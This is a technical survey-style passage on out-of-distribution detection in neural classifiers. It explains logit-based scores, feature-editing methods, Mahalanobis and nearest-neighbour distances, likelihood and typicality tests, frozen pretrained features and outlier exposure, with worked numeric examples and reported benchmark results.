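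Neither result does much to establish how a network will respond to a fox. Kang and colleagues studied covariate shift, where the correct label is still one the network can choose. A fox looks much like a dog, so its features may not shrink at all. The constant answer can also be a confident one, because it depends on the training data. If 90% of the training photographs show dogs, a network that gets no information from an input will still answer "dog" with a probability near 0.9.

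The drift toward a constant answer can be useful if that answer is a safe one. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so the constant answer is to abstain. These networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier without a threshold almost never abstained, but it is a weak baseline because most real systems would at least apply a threshold to the softmax probability.

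### Softmax, maximum logit and energy

The maximum logit score skips the softmax step in Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline and uses the largest logit as it is. The energy score combines all the logits in a formula that *MM++* (2026), a paper on a rival detector, writes as

energy score = T log Σ exp(z_c / T),

where z_c is the logit of class c and T is a temperature, here 1. Some papers put a minus sign in front and call the result "energy", so that low energy means a familiar input.

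| Logits | Largest softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1,0) | 0.665 | 2 | 2.41 |
| (12,11,10) | 0.665 | 12 | 12.41 |
| (5,0,0) | 0.987 | 5 | 5.01 |
| (5,5,0) | 0.498 | 5 | 5.70 |

Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so it can't separate (2,1,0) from (12,11,10), but the maximum logit and the energy score can. A strong runner-up lowers the top softmax probability but raises the energy score. For example, (5,5,0) has a much lower softmax probability than (5,0,0) but a higher energy score, while the maximum logit is the same. An ordinary photograph that could be either a cat or a dog therefore looks unfamiliar if judged by softmax, but not if judged by energy.

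Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) argue in *Open-Set Recognition* for using the maximum logit because inputs from unknown classes tend to have smaller features, and softmax removes much of that difference. Switching from softmax to maximum logit raised AUROC on all six of their small benchmarks, by 0.003 to 0.035.

This may not hold for every network, because the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. The loss is identical for logits of (2,1,0) and (12,11,10), so it doesn't directly reward a higher level of logits on familiar inputs. Whether that level is informative depends on what else happens in training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared the three scores on three networks. By FPR@95, softmax did best on ResNet-50d, energy on MobileNetV3 and maximum logit on a Swin Transformer. Someone choosing between the scores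 therefore has to test them on the network they plan to use.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult proposed to add the missing "none of these" to the output. Their method, OpenMax, works on the logits of a network that has already finished training:

1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the training examples that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those examples lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution (a standard model for extreme values) to the largest distances. They used the largest 20.
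3. For a new input, take the classes with the highest logits, ten for instance. The Weibull distribution turns the distance to each class average into a probability that the input is an outlier for that class.
4. Reduce each of these logits in proportion to the outlier probability, with the strongest reduction for the top class. Add up everything removed and make it the logit of an extra class, "unknown".
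5. Apply softmax to the longer list. Reject the input if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

Take three classes, logits of (6,3,0) and an outlier probability of 0.9 for each class. With all three classes under revision, the weights by rank are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The top logit loses 6 × 0.9 × 2/3 = 3.6 and the next loses 3 × 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.9. That leaves (2.4, 2.1, 0) and gives "unknown" a logit of 4.5. Softmax alone would have given the top class 95%, but OpenMax gives "unknown" 82%. With outlier probabilities of 0.1, the top class would have kept 93%. (The formula printed in the paper has exp(−…) where its text calls for the Weibull distribution function, 1 − exp(−…). This example follows the text.)

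OpenMax's score depends on distance from the class averages, so Bendale and Boult could prove that OpenMax limits open space risk, which softmax does not. Their proof covers risk measured over logit vectors, not images.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax in 2016 on AlexNet, an early image network. They used 50,000 photographs from the 1,000 known classes, 15,000 from other classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which people can't recognize but the network labels confidently. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, or 4.3% of the total. Half the unknown images were fooling images, which OpenMax handles especially well, so the gain on ordinary new classes was probably smaller. Bendale and Boult say that an unknown class close to a known one, such as another species of shark, may produce a logit vector too similar to the known class's to reject. The threshold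 in step 5 is partly for such cases.

### Editing the features before scoring

Several later methods change the feature vector before the final layer computes the logits, and then apply the energy score. ReAct (2021) caps every feature at a limit set by a percentile of the training features, on the theory that unfamiliar inputs often produce a few abnormally large features, which inflate the logits. ASH (2023) sets most features to zero, keeping only the largest ones. SCALE (2024) enlarges all the features.

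One of ASH's three versions uses the same enlargement factor as SCALE. The factor is e^r, where r = Q/Q_p, Q is the sum of all the features, and Q_p is the sum of those above a chosen percentile. For example, if the features are (6,3,2,1,0) and the percentile keeps the top two, Q is 12, Q_p is 9, r is about 1.33 and the factor is about 3.79.

| Method | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, limit 4 | Cut larger values down to the limit | (4, 3, 2, 1, 0) |
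| ASH-P | Set all but the largest to zero | (6, 3, 0, 0, 0) |
| ASH-B | As ASH-P, then replace the rest with their mean | (4.5, 4.5, 0, 0, 0) |
| ASH-S | As ASH-P, then multiply by e^r | (22.8, 11.4, 0, 0, 0) |
| SCALE | Multiply everything by e^r | (22.8, 11.4, 7.6, 3.8, 0) |

The factor is smaller when the top features hold more of the total. An input with features (6,5,1,0,0) also has a sum of 12, but its factor is only 2.98. SCALE therefore helps if unfamiliar inputs have more concentrated features than familiar ones, because it then enlarges the features of familiar inputs more. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) tested the statistical condition behind this on four standard test set-ups and found that it failed in three.

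They also found a worse problem, which is that the argument for the factor assumes features are never negative. This holds if the network applies ReLU just before its final layer, but only two of the ten high-scoring image networks they list do that. With features (6,3,−4,−4,−4), Q is −3, r is −0.33 and the factor is 0.72, so a step meant to enlarge the features shrinks them. The AUROC values below show the effect in their results for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

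| Score | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| ReAct | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| ASH-S | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| SCALE | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Ranked Activation Shift | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

ASH-S and SCALE look best on ResNet-50, the network on which researchers usually test such methods. On ViT-B/16, a transformer, ASH-S does far worse than chance, mostly ranking unfamiliar images as more familiar than images from the training distribution. Even ReLU features don't guarantee a gain. On a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, energy alone reached 0.90, and ReAct, SCALE and all three versions of ASH lowered it.

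Ranked Activation Shift is Guglielmo and Masana's own proposal, so the results in its row need independent confirmation. It sorts the features of each training image by size and averages them rank by rank. For a new input, it replaces the largest feature with the average largest value, the second-largest with the average second-largest value, and so on, keeping only the order of the input's features. LTS, another repair, from 2025, sets negative features to zero before computing the ratio r, then multiplies the logits by r² without changing the features, according to *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

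### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. The system averages the networks' probabilities for each class and uses the largest average as its score. For example, if three networks that classify images as "dog" or "cat" give a fox probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 for "dog", the score is 0.6. The networks' individual confidences are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, with the 0.8 for "cat", so their disagreement lowers the score.

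The average prediction alone does not show why the networks are uncertain. Two networks that both answer 50% cat and 50% dog have the same average as two that are certain of opposite answers. Entropy, −Σ p log p, can separate these cases if the average entropy of the individual networks is subtracted from the entropy of the average prediction. The difference is 0 when both networks are undecided and 0.69 when they are certain of opposite answers. It should be low for a photograph that is ambiguous in itself, while a high value suggests that the training data did not determine the answer and the networks learned different ones.

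Averaging an ensemble's predictions doesn't help if the networks all make the same mistake. Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to every ReLU network in the ensemble, so on a sufficiently enlarged input each one gives some class a confidence near 1. The average for a class is then roughly the fraction of networks that chose it, which is about 0.67 if two of three networks agree and about 1 if all three do. Networks trained on the same cats and dogs may well all classify a fox as a dog.

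There is little direct evidence on how well ensembles detect OOD inputs. Hein and colleagues dismiss them in a single remark that cites a study of disease detection. Vaze and colleagues report that an ensemble, added as the last of several improvements, raised AUROC on one benchmark, but they leave it out of their main comparison because it would have been unfair to single networks. An ensemble of five networks also takes about five times as much computing as one.

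### Does a more accurate classifier reject better?

Those improvements fit a broader claim by Vaze and colleagues that the better a network classifies the known classes, the better it rejects unknown ones. Across small benchmarks and three training methods, they found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and AUROC. Across different kinds of network trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes were close in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 when they were distant. Among ResNets alone, the correlation was 0.99 or higher.

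They then used this to improve the old softmax baseline. Longer training, more varied image alterations and softened labels raised its AUROC on TinyImageNet, their hardest small benchmark, from 0.577 to 0.827. Changing the score to maximum logit added only another 0.003. With the same training improvements, a more elaborate method performed almost exactly as well on average as the maximum logit. Many published gains may therefore have come from better training rather than from the new scores credited with them.

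Their explanation is less convincing than the correlation. They argue that more accurate classifiers tend to be better calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. But this calibration describes inputs from the known classes, so it isn't direct evidence of how a classifier will respond to foxes.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested whether detection improves with accuracy across 56 networks of the same type, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different recipes. They ran 21 detectors on eight sets of unfamiliar images. Up to 76.2% accuracy, the level reached by the standard recipe, detection improved with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Most of the networks in that range had trained on deliberately disturbed images, which lowers accuracy. Above 76.2%, detection was flat or slightly worse as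 accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.08). Krumpl and colleagues also cite large-scale tests in which Wang and colleagues found a negative relationship.

The findings are consistent if network size explains part of the earlier correlation. The ResNets that Vaze and colleagues compared differed in depth, and a larger network can be better at both tasks. Changing how the same network is trained may raise accuracy and still damage the signals a detector uses. Krumpl and colleagues point to training methods that blend images or paste pieces of one into another. These methods compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more.

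The size of this effect depends on the detector. Detection performance fell most for SCALE and ReAct as classifier accuracy rose past the standard level, while some scores based on the whole distribution of outputs or on features from many layers hardly changed. A team that retrains its classifier for a few extra points of accuracy should therefore test its detector again, even if the classes and type of network haven't changed.

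## Scoring an input by its distance from the training data

Distance scores measure how far an input's feature vector lies from the feature vectors of the training examples. Logits reduce the feature vector to one number per class, which can discard the information that made an input look unusual. For example, a fox's features might lie far from those of every training dog but still point in the direction that raises the logit for "dog". Distance scores need no change to the network, and they differ mainly in how they describe the region that the training examples occupy.

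### The Mahalanobis score

The features of a class usually vary widely in some directions and very little in others, so a distance that is ordinary in one direction can be extreme in another. Euclidean distance ignores this, but the Mahalanobis distance corrects for it. When the features vary independently, it divides each squared deviation from the class mean by the variance in that direction and adds up the results.

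If a class is centred at (0,0), with a variance of 4 in the first direction and 0.25 in the second, the point (3,0) has a Mahalanobis score of 3²/4 = 2.25 and the point (0,2) has a score of 2²/0.25 = 16. The point (0,2) scores higher even though it is closer to the centre in plain distance (2 units rather than 3), because it is 4 standard deviations from the mean and (3,0) is only 1.5.

When features are correlated, the formula uses a covariance matrix Σ, which records how each pair of features varies together. For a feature vector z and a class with mean μ_c, the score is

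D_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Strictly speaking this is a squared distance, though most papers just call it the distance. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned it into a detector for trained networks:

1. Compute the mean feature vector of each class from the training examples.
2. Subtract from each training example the mean of its class, and compute one covariance matrix from everything that remains. All classes share this matrix.
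3. For a new input, compute D_c for every class and keep the smallest value.
4. Reject the input if that value exceeds a threshold.

In practice, the classes have to share a covariance matrix because ImageNet has too few images per class to estimate a separate one for each. With 1,024 features, a covariance matrix has 524,800 distinct entries, and each class has only about a thousand images.

The method assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues argue that such clouds would produce class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, so the features of a softmax classifier "might also" be Gaussian. But other shapes can produce probabilities of that form too, so the features need not be Gaussian. They also found that assigning images to the nearest class mean by this distance was about as accurate as softmax. This is good evidence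 that the means are in sensible places, but weak evidence about the shape of the clouds.

Their best results also relied on slightly altering the input's pixels before scoring, to bring it closer to the nearest class, and on combining distances from several layers of the network, with weights fitted on validation samples. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers, FPR@95 was 67.5% for the softmax baseline, 45.5% for the distance alone and 3.6% with both additions. Müller and Hein (2025) note in *Mahalanobis++* that later work has moved to using only the features just before the logits. The best figures from 2018 therefore don't describe what most people now call the Mahalanobis method.

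### Subtracting the distance to everything

The Mahalanobis score is good at flagging inputs very unlike the training data, but much less good at flagging inputs that resemble it. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) investigated why, using a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. They split the score into contributions from separate directions, starting with those in which the features vary most. The first 120 directions contributed more to the score for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. The remaining directions contributed about the same for both, but made up a large part of the total and so obscured the difference.

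Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis, fits one more Gaussian to the entire training set without regard to class, and subtracts the distance to it:

relative score = D_c(z) − D_0(z), taking the smallest value over the classes c.

To see what the subtraction does, suppose one feature separates two classes, with means of −3 and 3 and a variance of 1 within each class. If the classes are equally common, that feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 + 9 = 10 over both classes together. Another 100 features are unrelated to class, each with a variance of 1. Together they add about 100 to the distance, give or take 14 from one input to the next.

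| Value of the useful feature | Distance to nearest class | Distance to the whole training set | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (ordinary class member) | 0 + about 100 | 0.9 + about 100 | −0.9 |
| 0 (between the classes) | 9 + about 100 | 0 + about 100 | 9 |

In the second column, random variation of about 14 hides a real difference of 9. But for any single input, the 100 other features add the same amount to both distances, so subtracting one distance from the other cancels their contribution. In a simulation of this kind by Ren and colleagues, the subtraction raised AUROC from 0.83 to 1.

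The same cancellation also makes the relative score miss some unusual inputs. If an input is unusual only in features that don't distinguish the classes, the difference appears in both distances and cancels out. This suggests using the relative score to detect inputs like foxes, but not relying on it alone to detect faulty inputs or ones very unlike the training data.

With networks trained from scratch, the relative score reached an AUROC of 0.810 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, compared with 0.749 for the plain distance. On genetic sequences, it raised AUROC from 0.531, barely better than guessing, to 0.690. The old softmax baseline scored 0.801 and 0.665 on the same tests, so much of the improvement only made up for the plain distance's poor results. Most of the advantage also disappeared when Ren and colleagues fine-tuned large pretrained networks on the known classes. A fine-tuned vision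 transformer scored 0.944 with the plain distance and 0.931 with the relative one. They suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't help separate the classes, which leaves less for the subtraction to remove.

Genetic sequences were the exception, and the plain distance score was also unstable on them. Between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, its AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.53, while the network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative score improved along with accuracy and then levelled off.

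Another option is to adjust the covariance matrix. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also found the plain distance weak on near-OOD images, and reports that this adjustment improved both the plain and the relative score.

### Why normalising the features helps

Müller and Hein found a different fault, in the length of the feature vectors. If a class formed a Gaussian cloud in a thousand dimensions, its feature vectors would all have nearly the same length, because of distance concentration. In SwinV2-B, a transformer trained on ImageNet, the lengths varied much more than that, both within and between classes. Longer vectors got larger distances, whether or not the image was familiar.

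For example, suppose class A has a mean of (10,0), class B has a mean of (0,2), and both have a variance of 4 in each direction. An image of class A with unusually strong features, at (14,0), scores 4²/4 = 4. An unfamiliar image with weak features, at (1,1), is close to class B and scores (1² + 1²)/4 = 0.5. By this score, the unfamiliar image is much more ordinary than the image of class A.

Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means and the covariance matrix, so only the vector's direction counts. The image from class A then sits at (1,0), in the same direction as its class mean. The unfamiliar image moves to (0.71,0.71), halfway between the directions of the two classes, so it matches neither.

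For SwinV2-B, this lowered FPR@95 from 58.2% to 31.3% on NINCO, a test set from which images of known classes have been removed. Müller and Hein then tried 44 publicly available ImageNet networks on five sets of unfamiliar images. The average FPR@95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and normalising helped all but three networks. Two of those three came from a training recipe that already produces feature vectors of regular length, which fits the explanation well. Müller and Hein were testing their own method, but a test on 44 networks that other people trained is harder to bias than the usual test on one or two.

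Normalising also fixed a failure on plain black or single-colour images, which produce weak features and so are often accepted by the ordinary Mahalanobis score. Across 17 sets of such artificial images, the detector for SwinV2-B accepted at least 10% of the images in ten sets before normalising and in none afterwards.

Normalising the feature vectors removes differences in their size, which make the maximum logit score more effective when unfamiliar inputs have smaller features. But Müller and Hein found that in some networks unfamiliar images don't have smaller features, so losing this signal may do little harm.

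### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

A detector can also do without any assumption about the shape of the clouds. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied a standard test to the features of each class and found that they weren't normally distributed. Their method keeps the training features themselves:

1. Run every training image through the network, take the features just before the final layer, divide each vector by its length and store it.
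2. Do the same with the new input.
3. Compute the distance from the new vector to every stored vector, sort the distances and take the k-th smallest.
4. Accept the input if this distance is at or below a threshold, usually one that accepts 95% of in-distribution data.

Unlike the nearest-neighbour voting rule, this procedure does not use the neighbours' labels. The network still labels each accepted input.

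In two dimensions, vectors of length one lie on a circle, so an angle is enough to specify each one. Suppose the stored cats lie at 0°, 10° and 20° and the stored dogs at 90°, 100° and 110°. The distance between two points that are θ apart is 2 sin(θ/2). With k = 3, an input at 12° scores 0.21, its distance from the third-nearest point, the cat at 0°. An input at 55°, between the two groups, scores 0.77. A threshold of 0.5 rejects only the second input.

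Adding one stray training image at 54° puts the input at 55° only 0.02 from a stored example, so it passes with k = 1. With k = 3, it still scores 0.60 and fails. As in voting, a larger k protects against stray examples but works against rare classes. If k is 50 and a class has 20 training images, at least 30 of the 50 nearest neighbours must come from other classes, so even a typical member of that class can look unfamiliar.

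Sun and colleagues used validation to choose k from values between 1 and 5,000, settling on 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. When they stored only a random 1% of the ImageNet features, the best k fell proportionally, to 10. FPR@95 was 54.3%, against 54.7% with all the features stored, and the detector was as fast as the softmax baseline. Averaging the distances to the k nearest neighbours gave about the same result as using the k-th alone. Leaving out normalisation, by contrast, raised FPR@95 by about 61 points.

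On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and five sets of unfamiliar images, the nearest-neighbour method had an average FPR@95 of 29.15%, compared with 37.94% for Mahalanobis on the same network. This result did much to popularise nearest-neighbour detection, but Mahalanobis was better on three of the five sets. On house numbers, for example, it wrongly accepted 9% of the images, while the nearest-neighbour method accepted 28%. Its average was worse because it did so badly on the other two sets, including photographs of places, where it accepted 84% and the nearest-neighbour method accepted 48%.

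Training made a bigger difference than the choice of score. Supervised contrastive training pulls the features of same-class images together and pushes different classes apart, which leaves more empty space between the groups. It cut the average for the nearest-neighbour score from 29.15% to 11.07%, while a Mahalanobis detector on the same network reached 16.52%. On ImageNet, it cut the nearest-neighbour average from 54.7% to 38.5%.

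These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the ranking hasn't held up. Across the 44 networks that Müller and Hein tested, the nearest-neighbour score averaged 48.9%, worse than plain Mahalanobis at 42.5%. As with the scores based on logits, the better choice depends on the network, and it can differ even between networks of the same design. On one ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis had an FPR@95 of 25.7% and the nearest-neighbour score 54.3%. On another ViT-B/16, pretrained on the same images but with a different recipe, Mahalanobis had 54.2% and the nearest-neighbour score 47.5%.

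Detecting unknown objects in driving scenes also depends on the network. In *Far Away in the Deep Space*, Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022) scored each small region of a road scene by its average distance to the closest three of 100,000 stored features. They measured average precision, which is high when the regions with the largest scores belong to unknown objects. On photographs of unusual objects on roads, average precision was 28% with features from a ResNet and 79% with features from a small vision transformer.

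A large distance also doesn't mean that the classifier will be wrong. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise vehicles in simulated radar images with heavy artificial noise added. Using only training-style images, they computed each one's distance to its nearest neighbour among the others and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances. When they tested the same kind of simulated images without the noise, the detector flagged 48% to 92% of them, depending on the network, although the classifiers labelled 91% to 99% of the set correctly. It flagged only 16% to 32% of real radar images, although the classifiers were less accurate on those, at 69% to 87%.

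Among the real images, all four networks made more mistakes on flagged images than on accepted ones, so the flags were somewhat informative. But the distance reacted more strongly to clean images, a covariate shift that the classifiers handled easily, than to the shift that caused errors. The detector flagged all the photographs of household objects and all the pure noise images.

### Combining features with logits

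Distances and logits can fail on different inputs, so combining them may work better than using either alone. Galesso and colleagues rescaled their neighbour distance and an energy score to similar ranges and added them. With the ResNet, FPR@95 on the road photographs was 63% for the energy score, 55% for the distance and 42% for the sum. The sum helped less with the transformers, whose distances already worked well.

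ViM (virtual-logit matching) is the best-known combination. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) describes it as joining feature residuals with logit information. A residual is the part of a feature vector that remains after removing the main directions in which the training features vary. Familiar inputs should have short residuals, because those main directions describe them well. ViM multiplies the residual's length by a fixed factor to match the scale of the largest logits on the training data, then uses the result as the logit of an extra class. The softmax probability of that class is the OOD score.

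If the network's logits are (6, 3, 0) and the residual's length is multiplied by 3.5, a residual of length 1 gives the extra class a logit of 3.5 and a probability of about 7%. A residual of length 2 gives it a logit of 7 and a probability of about 72%, even though the network's own logits haven't changed. Larger network logits would lower that probability again, so a confident prediction can outweigh a moderately odd feature vector. OpenMax also adds an "unknown" class, but it uses distances between logit vectors, so it can't use information the final layer has discarded.

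The table compares the scores by FPR@95 in percent. The first column of results comes from Müller and Hein, and the other two from Oh and colleagues, who tested a single ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet.

| Score | Average over 44 networks | ViT-B/16, near-OOD | ViT-B/16, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 52.7 | 81.9 | 51.7 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 48.9 | 70.5 | 31.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 66.1 | 30.0 |
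| ViM | 41.9 | 73.8 | 29.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8 | 65.4 | 28.8 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9 | not tested | not tested |

All of these scores clearly outperform the softmax baseline, with the largest gain on far-OOD images. Every distance score in the table still accepts about two thirds or more of the near-OOD images. Oh and colleagues' own method compares an image's pattern of active features with the usual pattern for its class. It does better on far-OOD images, accepting 24.8% of them, but still accepts 65.2% of near-OOD images.

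### When unfamiliar inputs look too likely

Up to an additive constant, the squared Mahalanobis distance is −2 times the logarithm of a Gaussian density. Rejecting inputs with large distances therefore means rejecting those in regions where training data are sparse. It seems natural to extend this approach by training a generative model, which learns the probability density of whole images, and rejecting any image to which the model assigns a low likelihood.

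Scoring inputs by their likelihood can fail badly. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues (2018, 2019) showed that generative models can give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists results for a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the model's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.091, meaning that in about 91% of pairs with one image from each set, it ranked the house number as more familiar. With the roles reversed, the AUROC was 0.990. House numbers apparently get high likelihoods whichever set the model was trained on.

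Barkley and colleagues explain the paradox by pointing out that samples may not lie where the density is highest. The density of a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions is highest at the centre and falls with distance, but the available volume grows with distance. The two effects balance at a distance of about √100 = 10, and nearly all samples lie in a thin shell there, with distances that vary by only about 0.7. The density at the centre is e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times as high as on the shell, but practically no samples land near the centre. A point at the centre is therefore highly abnormal even though it has the highest density.

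If the average squared distance is 100, values of 20 and 180 are equally far from average, but a detector that rejects only large distances accepts the 20. The same problem occurred in practice when the Mahalanobis score failed to flag the black images because their features were weak.

A typicality test compares an input's likelihood with the values that are usual for familiar data, and flags the input if its likelihood is unusually low or unusually high. In the results that Barkley and colleagues list, the test proposed by Nalisnick and colleagues separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.870, but from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of only 0.548. The test doesn't help when unfamiliar images have about the same likelihood as familiar ones, as one would expect of similar photographs of different objects. With photographs of faces as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar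 data, the test scored 0.634, while the diffusion model's plain likelihood scored 0.814. This comparison is rough because the two scores come from different kinds of generative model.

The likelihood ratio, another fix, divides the likelihood under the main model by the likelihood under a second model of the general background. Ren and colleagues got the idea for relative Mahalanobis from it. In the same list, it scores only 0.064 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, so a method that works on features doesn't always work on whole images.

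### Detection on frozen pretrained features

Density methods do much better on the features of a large pretrained network than on raw images. Barkley and colleagues tested this without class labels, using frozen networks (ones they didn't train any further). They compared two quite different detectors on 59 pairings of a network with a task, 51 for images and 8 for text.

The global detector is a Mahalanobis score with a single mean and a single covariance matrix for all the familiar data, since there are no labels from which to compute class means. The local detector, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the frozen features and uses it for a typicality test. At each point z, the model estimates s(z), the direction and steepness in which the log density rises, and κ(z), which measures how sharply the log density curves. The statistic is

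T(z) = |s(z)|² / κ(z).

For the standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, |s(z)|² is the squared distance from the centre and κ is 100. T is therefore about 1 on the shell, 0 at the centre and 1.96 at a distance of 14. Real features aren't Gaussian, so the detector learns which values of T are usual for familiar data and flags inputs with unusual values.

With DINOv3-L, a large image network trained without labels, ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 0.943 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Ren and colleagues got a similar result, 0.944, from a vision transformer fine-tuned on the labelled classes. As with CLIP, the network's training images surely included both kinds of object, so "unfamiliar" here means different from the data used to fit the detector.

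The choice of detector mattered less as the networks grew. The next table gives the AUROC for 200 ImageNet classes, averaged over two difficult sets of near-OOD images.

| Network | Global Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S (small) | 0.707 | 0.614 | 0.093 |
| DINOv3-B (medium) | 0.797 | 0.834 | 0.037 |
| DINOv3-L (large) | 0.887 | 0.882 | 0.005 |

On easy tests, the gap between two detectors has to shrink as both scores approach 1, but the scores here still have room to rise. Moving from the small network to the large one raised each detector's score by at least 0.18, about twice the largest gap between them. The trend is based on only two detectors and three sizes of network from one family, so it may not hold for other detectors or networks.

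The language results look similar. Barkley and colleagues averaged each model's internal features over all the words of a text and scored the average. They tested this on CLINC150, which mixes requests that a digital assistant supports with requests it doesn't, and on SST, which mixes film reviews with texts from other sources.

| Language model | CLINC150, global | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, global | SST, ReSCOPED |
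|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

With BERT, an older model, each detector does better on one test, while with Qwen3-4B they perform almost equally. A larger model didn't always improve the global score, since BERT's 0.965 on film reviews is the best result in that column.

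Barkley and colleagues conclude that frozen features rival or beat methods that use labels and fine-tuning. On CLINC150, that depends on which fine-tuned models the features are compared with. Qwen3-4B beats the fine-tuned BERT detectors in their table, the best of which reaches 0.821, but those detectors didn't use the intent labels. Ren and colleagues reported 0.979 for a BERT model fine-tuned on labelled requests, with an ordinary Mahalanobis score on top. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but labels may still be useful to a team that already has them.

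Frozen features also take little extra compute to use, because a language model computes them anyway when it reads a prompt. A system can score the prompt and refuse it, or send it elsewhere, before the model writes anything. For Qwen3-4B, ReSCOPED added about 5.4 milliseconds on one Nvidia 4090 graphics card. Scores taken after the first few words of a prompt can be unstable because they average over very little text. The global Mahalanobis score doesn't need the extra diffusion model, so it is the simpler choice when the two detectors perform alike.

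## Using example outliers and names for the unknown

Scores based on logits or distances use only examples of the known classes, so they treat everything else alike. But a system's designer usually has some idea what else might turn up. Someone building a cat-and-dog classifier can collect pictures of other things, or just list names such as "fox", "rabbit" and "aeroplane".

### Training on example outliers

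Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be unsure about a chosen set of outliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned trained networks with the loss

loss = average of −log p_y(x) over training inputs x + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ_c log p_c(x′) over outliers x′,

where p_c is the softmax probability of class c, y is the correct class and K is the number of classes. The weight λ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the classes. With two classes, an outlier that gets probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 adds 2.31 to the second average, one that gets 0.82 and 0.18 adds 0.96, and an even split adds 0.69. After this training, the old softmax baseline can serve as the score.

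The method needs a large, varied set of outliers, which can be unlabeled. For small images, Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from the web, and removed the images that also appear in CIFAR. For larger images, they used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, and removed the images in the usual 1,000-class version. The table shows AUROC averaged over several kinds of outlier images that the networks had not trained on.

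| Known classes | Outliers used in training | Softmax baseline | After outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Tiny Images | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet-22K | 0.665 | 0.906 |

To catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, the CIFAR-10 system had to flag 34.9% of the familiar ones before outlier exposure and 9.5% afterwards. The outliers didn't have to resemble the test images. The house-number classifier trained on outliers from ordinary photographs, yet it got better at flagging emoji-like icons and letters of the alphabet.

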